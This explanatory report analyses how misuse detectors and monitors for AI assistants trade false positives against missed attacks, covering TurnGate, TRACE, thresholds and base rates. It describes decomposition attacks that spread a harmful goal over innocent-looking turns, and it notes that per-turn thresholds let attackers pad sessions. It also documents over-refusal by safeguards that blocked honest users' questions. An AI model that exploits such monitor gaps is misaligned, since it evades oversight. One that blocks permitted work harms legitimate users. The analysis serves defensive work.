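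The pattern of results helps explain a failure. A detector that flags A and C but not B and D is responding to the phrases. Corll's formula, with the added category of continuation phrases, would do this as long as the attacks contained nothing else on its list. A detector that flags all four is probably responding to the subject of logins. A detector that flags none would get a perfect score on a test without attacks.

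Four conversations are too few to establish a rate, so the developers need many more tasks, each with a version A and a version B. The tasks should be different pieces of work, such as cleaning up a database or moving a website, because the developers would learn little more from a hundred rewordings of the login-log session than from one.

Suppose the developers require the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate to be below 2%. The number of flags they can accept depends on the number of tasks:

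| Harmless tasks | Most flags allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 300 | 1 | 20% |
| 500 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

With 149 tasks, a detector that meets the standard comfortably would still fail most of the time. A thousand tasks are therefore worth the effort. The detector passes if it meets all three of these conditions, at a threshold that the developers chose beforehand on other conversations:

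1. **False positives.** It flags at most 12 of the 1,000 harmless sessions with continuation phrases.
2. **Effect of the phrases.** The phrases don't make a flag clearly more likely. The developers look only at tasks where versions A and B got different results. If the phrases had no effect, those tasks would split about evenly. If 12 tasks differed and the detector flagged version A in at least 10 of them, the chance of such a lopsided split would be only 1.9%, and the detector would fail. The developers can set the limit at 5%.
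3. **Recall.** It flags at least 170 of 200 different attacks, half of them with continuation phrases and half without. This puts the 95% lower bound on recall above 80%, so a detector can't pass by flagging nothing.

The login-log session should be a separate check that the detector must always pass. Otherwise it could be among the 12 permitted false positives, and the engineer would be blocked in every release. The developers should also replace some of the 1,000 tasks regularly, because each time they adjust the detector after a failure, they fit it a little more closely to those tasks.

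## When the same questions fit a harmless user and an attacker

Suppose a thief has copied another company's login log and sends an assistant the engineer's five messages, word for word. The thief wants to get into other people's accounts and is lying about "our test server". If the assistant's replies are also the same, a detector that works only from the conversation has identical input in both cases, so it will flag both people or neither unless it flags at random.

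Attackers and honest users usually differ a little more than this. How much they differ determines how well any detector can do.

### The lowest possible error

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the conversations of two groups differ. For any set of conversations, we can compare the share of attacks that fall in the set with the share of harmless conversations that do. TV is the largest gap between these shares across all possible sets. It is 0 if both groups produce every conversation equally often, and 1 if no conversation could come from both.

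The conversations that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall minus its false-positive rate can't exceed TV. The miss rate is 1 minus recall, which gives a limit for every detector:

(false-positive rate + miss rate) ÷ 2 ≥ (1 − TV) ÷ 2

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) proves the same limit in terms of accuracy and notes that it is a classical result. A detector reaches the limit by flagging every conversation with a likelihood ratio above 1.

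Here is an invented example with three kinds of conversation about login logs:

| What the user asks for | Harmless users | Attackers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts and summaries only | 50% | 20% |
| A replay script, with a reason | 30% | 30% |
| A replay script, without a reason | 20% | 50% |

The largest gap is 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.3 and the average error is at least (1 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 35%. A detector that flags only the bottom row has a false-positive rate of 20% and misses 50% of attacks. If it also flags the middle row, its false-positive rate rises to 50% and it misses 20% of attacks. Both rules have an average error of 35%, and no rule does better. The limit also means a detector with a false-positive rate of 10% would miss at least 60% of attacks.

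A more capable model can't get below this limit, because the limit depends on the detector's input, not on how the detector processes that input. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper about people who try to copy a model by sending it many queries, states that if real users sometimes behave exactly like attackers, catching the attackers means flagging those users too.

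But real detectors can do much worse than the limit. Xu asked nine language models to tell whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. When the leaked values were statistically identical to the correct ones, all nine did about as well as chance, the best possible result. Xu then made the leaks obvious, for example by giving a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field closed 61% of the gap. So a detector's high error rate doesn't prove that honest users and attackers are indistinguishable, because the developer may have given it poor instructions.

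Some evidence suggests that the limit matters in practice. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared pieces of attacks with harmless requests for the same functions. After they removed a telltale phrase from the harmless requests, the detectors' scores separated the two groups about as well as chance. Sun and colleagues reported a rate of under 0.2% for TwinGate, but they measured it on general collections of instructions, where probably few requests would have been as useful to an attacker.

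*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which studies groups of automated accounts that explore a web service together, derives the same limit and lists the operator's options. The operator can obtain new context, such as proof that the user has permission, which identity checks for professionals are meant to provide. Otherwise, the operator can disclose less or accept that some attacks will succeed.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

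*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor designed to limit disclosure only when the next answer would complete what someone needs to cause harm. It does not try to determine whether the user is malicious.

When the user sends a message, the assistant drafts a reply. Before the user receives it, TurnGate checks the draft along with the new message and the earlier conversation, then either lets the draft through or replaces it with a refusal. In the experiments, replacing the draft also ended the conversation.

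TurnGate would still treat the engineer and the thief alike if their conversations were identical. But if a draft would be little use for breaking into accounts, the engineer can have it, and giving it to the thief does little damage. The operator has to choose between helping the engineer and stopping the thief only when the draft would supply the last thing the thief needs. TurnGate can make that choice arise less often.

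This only works if the monitor receives the draft. In message 4, the engineer asks for a script that replays requests against a test server. The draft script might work only with a fixed address inside the company's network, or it might work against any server. The second version would be much more useful to the thief, but a monitor that received only the user's messages would have the same input in both cases.

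### The costs of blocking too early or too late

Shen and colleagues treat the decision as a stopping problem, in which someone receives information step by step and has to choose when to act. They call the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough information for a capable person to carry out the harmful goal the closure turn. A harmless conversation has no closure turn. During training, TurnGate gains or loses points according to when it blocks:

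| Conversation | When TurnGate blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never | Reward |
| Harmless | At any turn | Cost of a false block |
| Attack | At the closure turn | Reward |
| Attack | Before the closure turn | Cost of an early block |
| Attack | After the closure turn, or never | Cost of a miss |

The penalty for an early block can depend on how early it is. Shen and colleagues multiply a fixed penalty by 1 minus a credit for blocking close to the closure turn, and they consider three ways to calculate the credit. If an attack's closure turn is turn 4 and TurnGate blocks it at turn 3, the credit can be zero, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, or 0.75 squared, about 0.56.

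A monitor is penalised for blocking an attacker before the closure turn because an honest user could have had the same conversation up to that point. Blocking the attacker early harms no honest person, but a monitor that learns to block at that stage will block honest users too. The penalty gives the developer some protection against this even if the training data contains no harmless conversation with the same opening.

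### The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset

To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues needed attacks with a known closure turn and harmless conversations that resembled them. They built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones with similar vocabulary. They chose 200 harmful and 200 harmless goals in chemistry, and the same numbers in cybersecurity.

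An automated attacker then pursued each harmful goal by asking innocent-looking questions. It chose each question based on the previous answers and tried another route if the assistant refused. After each answer, a language model judged whether the attacker had enough information to achieve the goal. If so, the conversation ended, and the researchers recorded that turn as the closure turn. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked that the information was sufficient at that turn and insufficient one turn earlier.

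The same program continued each harmless conversation until it got a full answer. Running 20 conversations per goal produced 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The project's public code page, Graph-COM's *TurnGate*, includes all 16,000, so other developers can test their detectors on them.

One program generated the questions in both halves of the dataset, so a detector can't separate attacks from harmless dialogues by style. But the paired conversations share vocabulary, not questions, and a detector can often tell them apart from the questions alone. In one attack, the user moved from general questions about web security to an explicit request about a phishing site. In one harmless dialogue, the user asked about the sociology of drug trafficking. The dataset therefore tests detectors on hard negatives, but not on the case where an engineer and a thief ask the same questions.

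### Results

Shen and colleagues set aside 15% of the goals for testing. In the table, a harmless dialogue is flagged if the monitor blocked any turn, and an attack is missed if the monitor let the final answer through. The limit applies to the average in the last column.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues flagged | Attacks missed | Average error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
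| GPT-5.2, given only the user's messages | 35.2% | 41.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2, given the replies as well | 17.4% | 78.7% | 48.1% |
| Intention-analysis prompt, on GPT-OSS-120B | 97.7% | 4.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 99.8% | 50.0% |

A monitor that blocks nothing has an average error of 50%, and so does one that blocks everything. Llama Guard is close to the first case, and its false-positive rate was only 0.2% because it blocked almost nothing on this test. The intention-analysis prompt, which asks a model to describe the user's aim and then classify it, is close to the second, though its results depend heavily on the model. With GPT-5.2, it flagged 24.8% of harmless dialogues and missed 62.3% of attacks.

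TurnGate did better than either GPT-5.2 monitor on both kinds of error. It has only 4 billion parameters, but it was trained on this dataset, while GPT-5.2 was only given a prompt. TurnGate still interrupted one in six people who had a legitimate question, which is a high false-positive rate. Shen and colleagues call this rate of over-refusal low, but it is low only compared with some of the other monitors.

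Under the limit, a monitor can have these two error rates only if the total variation distance (TV) between the dataset's attacks and its harmless dialogues is at least 1 − (0.166 + 0.177), or about 0.66. The two groups therefore differ a great deal, and TurnGate would do worse on pairs that were closer to identical.

The false-positive rate is also less certain than 8,000 dialogues might suggest. The test set contains 60 harmless goals with 20 conversations each, and conversations about the same goal tend to be alike. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 19% if all the conversations were independent, but from about 9% to 28% if all 20 conversations about a goal always got the same result, because there would then be only 60 effective cases. The true uncertainty is somewhere in between.

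Comparing the two GPT-5.2 monitors doesn't show that access to replies helps. The monitor with the replies produced half as many false positives but missed nearly twice as many attacks, and its average error was worse. The monitors were also given different prompts. One was told to judge whether the user's requests together were malicious, and the other whether the current exchange produced harmful content. Training TurnGate with and without the drafts would be a cleaner test, but the main results don't include that comparison.

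Better evidence supports labelling the closure turn. Shen and colleagues trained the same small model with the same kind of input, but labelled only whole conversations as attacks or harmless. This version flagged 39.1% of the harmless dialogues and missed 8.9% of the attacks. TurnGate, with its turn-by-turn labels and rewards, produced less than half as many false positives but twice as many misses. A company that cared only about stopping attacks might prefer the version trained on whole-conversation labels.

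Even so, TurnGate's timing was poor. It blocked 41.4% of attacks at the closure turn and 40.9% too early, so about half of its successful blocks came before the answer it was supposed to wait for. Before the final stage of training, it missed 37.9% of attacks and blocked 27.8% too early, which means most of the later improvement in recall came from extra early blocks. This suggests that TurnGate partly learned to recognise where a conversation was heading, which can also count against an honest user.

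Other monitors have the same tendency. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents, including attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, most of the monitors in their main comparison caught between 78% and 96% of these attacks. But even the best monitor raised its first flag at the right time, after the agent's first harmful step and before it completed the task, in only about half of the attacks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came before the first harmful step.

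### Two readings of one conversation

*TRACE* handles ambiguous conversations by having the model write, before it replies, the strongest case that the user is harmless and the strongest case that the user is hostile. The model then scores each case from 1 to 10 for plausibility. The two scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so both can be high.

The model then gives the conversation an overall risk score from 1 to 5, which determines what it does:

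| Risk score | Meaning | Response |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Harmless, even if the topic is sensitive | Answer in full |
| 3 | Heading toward harm, but this answer would not be harmful | Answer in general terms |
| 4 or 5 | A useful answer would be harmful, or the intent is clear | Decline |

Choosing between 3 and 4 is similar to the problem TurnGate addresses, because it depends on whether a helpful answer would itself be harmful. But the model has to judge this before it writes the answer.

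Considering two readings of a request may keep a model from settling on one too quickly. *TRACE* compares its method with STAIR, another defence that reasons before replying. When a composer asked for a melody for an erotic film, the STAIR model focused on the topic and refused. The TRACE model scored the harmless reading 8 and the hostile reading 3, and answered. In ambiguous cases where the hostile score was 5 or 6, the TRACE model became steadily more likely to answer as the harmless score rose from 2 to 8.

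The results on over-refusal are very good:

| Model | Full answers on PHTest | Full answers on XSTest | Average success of seven attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 93.2% | 92.8% | 74.9% |
| The same model with TRACE training | 93.0% | 93.6% | 14.5% |
| STAIR | 44.1% | 62.0% | 31.4% |

PHTest contains 2,077 harmless prompts that sound harmful, like those in XSTest. TRACE made attacks succeed much less often while barely changing how often the model answered these prompts. However, each prompt is a single message, not a long session like the engineer's.

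It is also unclear how much the two readings contributed. In another experiment, the developers kept the two readings but removed the sensitive, harmless conversations from the second stage of training. They simplified the reward so that it no longer checked separately whether a reply was useful and whether it was a refusal. The share of PHTest prompts that the model failed to answer in full rose from 7.0% to 36.7%, while one attack method's success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Considering a harmless explanation therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal if the training rewards the model for refusing.

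The two readings can't separate the engineer from the thief either, since identical conversations would get the same scores. The middle response may still help, because both people would get a general answer instead of a refusal. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor with more options of this kind, including asking about the user's intent. Asking at least lets an honest user explain, though a thief can lie.

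### Who decides what is sufficient?

TurnGate's approach depends on knowing when someone has enough information to cause harm. A trained chemist might need only one missing detail, while a beginner might fail even with complete instructions. Shen and colleagues define sufficiency for "a capable actor", which leaves the judge to decide how capable. They acknowledge that the closure turn can vary with the attacker's knowledge and the choice of judge, and they call their labels estimates.

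The judge also had an advantage over TurnGate because the judge's instructions stated the harmful goal. It could compare each answer with that goal, while TurnGate has to infer what the user might be trying to do.

Language models don't always agree on when harm begins. Pramod and colleagues had two models mark the message in each of 40 transcripts where an agent first committed to something harmful. The models chose the same message in 27 transcripts (67.5%). These transcripts can contain dozens of messages, so some disagreement is unsurprising, and the task was slightly different from judging sufficiency. But if labels in the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset are similarly uncertain, some of the TurnGate blocks counted as early may have been correctly timed.

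People can agree well on coarser judgements. For *TRACE*, two graduate students independently labelled 200 conversations, choosing whether the model should answer in full, answer in general terms or decline. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement with the model that labelled the training data was 0.82 for one student and 0.81 for the other. An operator may therefore get more reliable labels by asking labellers what the assistant should do next than by asking for the exact turn at which a conversation became dangerous.

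A more serious problem is that Shen and colleagues labelled half of the dialogues in the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset harmless because they began with a harmless goal. The judge checked whether the answers met that goal, but not whether they would also have been enough to achieve a harmful one.

In the dialogue about drug trafficking, the stated goal was only to define the term, but the program went on to ask about "blind spots" in border enforcement, which either a sociologist or a smuggler might ask about. One of the GPT-5.2 monitors blocked the answer, and the dataset counts this as a false positive. That label is probably fair because the answer was general, but it would have been the same if the answer had been detailed enough to help a smuggler. Some of the 16.6% may therefore be answers that TurnGate was right to block by its own standard, even though blocking them disappointed a harmless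 user.

### From one subject to another

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other:

| Training subject | Test subject | Harmless dialogues flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 41.2% |

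Both kinds of error rose sharply when the subject changed. The false-positive rate roughly doubled in cybersecurity and rose tenfold in chemistry. The researchers call the loss of performance moderate, which seems to understate it. If TurnGate had learned to recognize in general when information is sufficient, the change of subject should have mattered less.

The versions trained and tested on a single subject also had much lower false-positive rates than the version trained on both (16.6%). A separate monitor for each subject might therefore serve users better, but this needs a larger test because each subject has only about 30 harmless test goals.

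TurnGate also lowered the success of attacks in 10 of 12 categories from other test suites, and it helped when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers instead of GPT-5.2. These experiments measured only the success of attacks, which a monitor can reduce by blocking more of everything, so they don't show whether honest users in those settings would fare as well.

### Matched pairs and ordinary users

The harmless dialogues are hard negatives, so TurnGate's false-positive rate across all users is probably well below 16.6%. But the program that wrote the dialogues keeps asking questions toward a single goal. Real users change their minds, paste in their own files and correct mistakes, so the dataset can't show how TurnGate responds to these behaviors.

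A more direct test of TurnGate's central idea would keep the user's messages the same and change only the reply. Pramod and colleagues did something similar with other monitors. They copied harmful transcripts up to the agent's first harmful step and replaced that step with a refusal. A monitor that judged only the agent's actions should have let these copies pass. Most monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of them, well above the 10% that the researchers allowed for ordinary harmless transcripts. Such instructions are evidently not enough to stop a monitor from reacting to the user's messages.

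Many of the people behind those copied transcripts would be attackers, so interrupting them may not matter much. Interrupting a victim who asks the same kind of question matters more. *HRGuard* (2026) tests a guard against people who use an assistant to manipulate someone close to them. It separately measures how often the assistant gives attackers harmful help and how often it helps victims recognise the danger, set boundaries or find support. A guard that refused to discuss manipulation at all would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

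## Thresholds, conversation length and the rarity of attacks

In Corll's test, the peak-plus-accumulation formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations, and about four in five of its flags were correct. Attacks made up 5.5% of that test, but they are probably much rarer on most chat systems. If so, most of the detector's flags there would be wrong.

### Why rare attacks mean mostly false alarms

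An operator can calculate precision for any share of attacks:

precision = (share of attacks × recall) ÷ (share of attacks × recall + share of harmless conversations × false-positive rate)

Here is the result for a million conversations, using Corll's two rates:

| Share of attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.5% | 49,940 | 11,340 | 81.5% |
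| 1 in 100 | 9,080 | 11,880 | 43.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 908 | 11,988 | 7.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 11,999 | 0.8% |

As attacks become rarer, the number of correct flags falls, but the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row. When 1 in 1,000 conversations is an attack, there are about 13 false flags for each correct one, and at 1 in 10,000 there are about 132. For half the flags to be correct at 1 in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. To confirm a rate that low, a developer would need about 3,300 harmless test conversations without a single flag.

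Operators rarely know how common attacks are, but they can use the flag rate to estimate an upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues ran a system on Anthropic's live traffic to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. If it caught 90% of these attacks (an assumed figure), at most 1 query in 1,800 was an attack of this kind, even if every flag was correct.

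Published tests use a far higher share of attacks than this. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that have gone wrong, for example by following instructions an attacker planted in a web page or email. In test sets with both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.879, but its precision was only 7.6% at a 2% attack rate and 0.4% at a 0.1% attack rate.

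Precision also depends on who the harmless users are. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A security company could therefore get three times as many false alarms per correct flag as a company whose staff mostly write emails.

The false-positive rate may be higher than the operator thinks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model it was monitoring. The study tested single prompts rather than conversations, but a fivefold rise in false positives, similar to the top of that range, would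 cut the precision of Corll's formula from 7% to about 1.5% when 1 in 1,000 conversations is an attack.

### When a probable false alarm is worth raising

Flagging can be worthwhile even at low precision, depending on how much harm a flag does to an honest user compared with the harm of missing an attack. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a callback before a large money transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

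An operator who wants the lowest expected cost should flag a conversation when

probability of an attack × cost of a miss > probability that it is harmless × cost of a false flag

Dividing both sides by the probability that it is harmless leaves the odds of an attack on the left. Those odds are the frequency of attacks divided by the frequency of harmless conversations, times the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Rearranging gives the rule:

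likelihood ratio > (harmless frequency ÷ attack frequency) × (cost of a false flag ÷ cost of a miss)

With attacks at 1 in 1,000, the first fraction is 999:

| A miss costs as much as | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance of an attack at that point |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 false flags | 100 | 9.1% |
| 500 false flags | 2 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 false flags | 0.1 | 0.01% |

In the second row, the operator should flag a conversation with only about a 0.2% chance of being an attack. In the third, the operator should flag everything except conversations that are at least ten times as typical of harmless users as of attackers. The invented phrase from earlier, with a ratio of 60, would justify a flag at 500 but not at 10, and "Building on that", with a ratio of 1.2, would not justify a flag at either value.

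The rule applies to each conversation individually. Flags from Corll's formula have an average ratio of about 76 (90.8 ÷ 1.2), but a conversation that barely reaches the threshold is weaker evidence than the average flag, and these borderline conversations are the ones affected by changing the threshold.

Google's developers used a version of this rule for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes are small classifiers that use numbers the main model already calculates, so they need almost no extra computation. To choose a threshold, the developers gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, which is equivalent to requiring a likelihood ratio of 10. Because these weights apply to rates, they already allow for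 the rarity of attacks. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false flag.

Hard negatives got a weight of 2, because Kramár and colleagues considered it acceptable to flag them occasionally. The low weight could be fair if it only reflected how rare such prompts are. If they made up 1 in 26 harmless prompts, weights of 2 for them and 50 for ordinary prompts would treat every user equally. But the data for choosing thresholds contained no hard negatives, so flags on people like the engineer did not affect the choice. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

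### Catastrophic harm and everyday coding

The case for a low threshold, which flags people on weak evidence, is that some misses could be disastrous. If one answer could help someone kill thousands of people, a miss is worse than a very large number of interrupted chats. Attackers can also try again, and a filter that catches 90% of attempts misses at least one of ten independent attempts 65% of the time.

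Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5. Its *fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that the model is based on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at hacking.

The safeguards caused serious problems for honest users. In launch week, Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would switch, but an immunologist set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

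Many of these false positives were avoidable. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts and updated the training data. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the new version blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the launch version. It gives no figure for missed attacks, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging less readily. Still, a company that lowers its threshold because a miss would be catastrophic has good reason to keep improving the classifier, since each improvement helps many people.

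The case for a low threshold is much weaker in everyday coding. A thief who can't get a log-replay script from an assistant can probably find or write one, so a miss adds little harm. If a miss does as much harm as ten false flags, the detector needs a ratio of about 100, which small steps and references to earlier answers won't provide. But some coding help is much more dangerous, such as finding an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use. The operator should therefore estimate the harm of a miss for the particular request, not for coding in general.

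*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only when a lot is at stake, which also raises the share of attacks among the cases checked. In the login-log session, that might mean checking message 4, which asks for a replay script, but not message 2, which asks for a count. Programmers may still have to wait for better detectors. As of September 2026, Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, for copying a model by training on its answers, and for developing advanced language models. It doesn't include cybersecurity, which programmers seem most likely to run into.

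### More turns, more chances of a false flag

A detector that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake. If each check of a harmless turn has a false-positive rate p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, this is 0.5% for 5 turns, 4.9% for 50 and 18.1% for 200.

Errors usually aren't independent, because whatever confuses the detector in one turn tends to come up again. Suppose 1% of harmless sessions concern a subject that the detector misjudges in 10% of turns, and it never errs in the others. The average error rate is still 0.1% per turn, but the results are very different:

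| Turns | All sessions, independent errors | All sessions, errors concentrated in 1% | Sessions on the misjudged subject |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 41% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 1.0% | Nearly 100% |

Correlated errors lower the overall rate, but the same people are flagged repeatedly. An engineer who works on login security every day could be one of them, and the operator would see only an overall rate of 1%, which looks reassuring.

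A rate per session is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions are. In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Heloir Yan argues that Anthropic's 5% rate per session may be comfortable for someone asking a few questions but not for an agent that works alone for eight hours.

### Flagging a conversation for any one turn

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, tested the effect of checking turns separately. They built BAGEL from nine small classifiers, each trained on a different dataset of single messages. For each input, it averages the scores of one, five or all nine classifiers. The test used 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them attacks. Each detector either scored the whole conversation as one text or scored each turn separately and flagged the conversation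 if any turn looked malicious.

In this table, the first figure is for the whole conversation and the second is for any one turn. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.2% → 23.9% | 11.4% → 29.1% | 1.8 → 1.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 10.0% → 19.6% | 16.5% → 22.5% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
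| BAGEL, one classifier | 59.3% → 86.2% | 76.8% → 88.3% | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| BAGEL, five classifiers | 74.8% → 89.4% | 89.4% → 94.6% | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| BAGEL, nine classifiers | 50.8% → 59.7% | 84.5% → 82.0% | 1.7 → 1.4 |

Flagging a whole conversation whenever any one turn was flagged raised the false-positive rate of every detector scored with and without that rule. The rule usually caught more attacks too, but in every case it made a flag weaker evidence of an attack. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were attacks, and a flag were only 1.2 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, raising flags would be worthwhile only if missing an attack were more than about 800 times as bad as a false flag.

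The BAGEL rows also fit the point about correlated errors. One version picks a single classifier at random, presumably again for each turn, so many different classifiers check a long conversation and one oversensitive classifier can flag it. That version's false-positive rate rose by 27 percentage points. The version that always uses all nine classifiers makes more consistent mistakes, and its rate rose by only 9 points.

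The absolute rates are probably much higher than ordinary users would face. Two of the three data sources are collections of attacks, so most of the harmless conversations presumably came from the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, which Shen and colleagues designed to be difficult. BAGEL can process only 512 tokens at a time, so it missed the end of some conversations when it scored them whole, which limits what can be concluded about the two methods from its rows.

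Scoring turns separately worked best on real chats in the GradSafe experiments described earlier. Those experiments fixed the false-positive rate for whole conversations at 10%, so the threshold already accounted for the number of turns scored. Hassan and colleagues instead used thresholds meant for single inputs, so each extra turn raised the risk of a false positive.

### Thresholds that allow for length

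An operator can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on complete conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do it. The operator collects harmless conversations, runs the detector after every turn, and counts how many conversations it would flag at any point. The threshold can then be as low as the target allows:

(conversations flagged + 1) ÷ (conversations tested + 1) ≤ target rate

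With 999 harmless conversations and a target of 1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99, no threshold can meet the target. The added 1s allow for the next conversation being worse than those in the sample. The method keeps the expected false-positive rate at or below the target, as long as future conversations resemble the sample. When Schirmer and colleagues tried it with Llama Guard on conversations between a model and people hired to attack it, the false-positive rate stayed within the target.

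The target is still an average over all session lengths. Suppose 95% of harmless sessions are short, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are long, with a rate of 10%. The overall rate is just under 1%, but long sessions are flagged 20 times as often as short ones. Separate targets for short and long sessions would reveal this, but the detector can't tell at turn 5 whether a session will reach turn 200, so its threshold for flagging would have to rise as the session went on. If errors are independent, a 1% limit allows a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per turn over 50 turns, but only 0.005% over 200. The detector would then be least sensitive late in a session, when a gradual-escalation attack reaches its goal, and an attacker could exploit this by adding harmless turns.

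Sequential tests handle unknown conversation length by keeping a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and whose average across harmless conversations never rises above 1. The chance that it ever reaches 100 in a harmless conversation is then at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts. Schirmer and colleagues compared their threshold with two versions of a sequential test called e-valuator. One version caught the largest number of unsafe conversations in the red-teaming data, but it raised its alarms later than the simple threshold did. The other, which is meant to be valid at any length, exceeded its target false-alarm rate in one set of tests on maths problems, presumably because it has to estimate how scores normally behave at each step.

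How a detector combines token scores also affects its error rates on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 1.1% of short ordinary prompts but 82.1% of the long ones. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long prompts, but it missed 99.1% of the attacks because the harmless text around them lowered the average. The probe they selected averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs and missed 3.0% of the attacks, so a single detector can keep both kinds of error low.

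### Cheap checks first

Anthropic's two-stage checking is another way to reduce false positives. Only the second stage, which uses more compute, can interrupt anyone, so the first can have a low threshold.

In the final version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage. Suppose 1 query in 1,000 is an attack and the probe sends on 99% of attacks (both figures are invented). Attacks then make up 1.8% of the second stage's traffic, 18 times their share of all traffic. If missing an attack is as bad as ten false flags, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a flag is about 5.5 at the second stage, compared with about 100 for unfiltered traffic.

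*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen for all traffic no longer suits the second stage, which sees a different mix of cases. The second stage must also add new evidence. If both detectors react to the same step-by-step phrasing, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. They combine the probe's score with the classifier's for the final decision.

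The results are impressive, but the final system didn't have the lowest refusal rate. The paper compares the system's 0.05% rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025, but it also gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for an earlier two-stage version. The final system's main advantages were lower computing needs and resistance to attack. It needed 3.5% of the previous generation's computing power, compared with 27.8% for the earlier two-stage version, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

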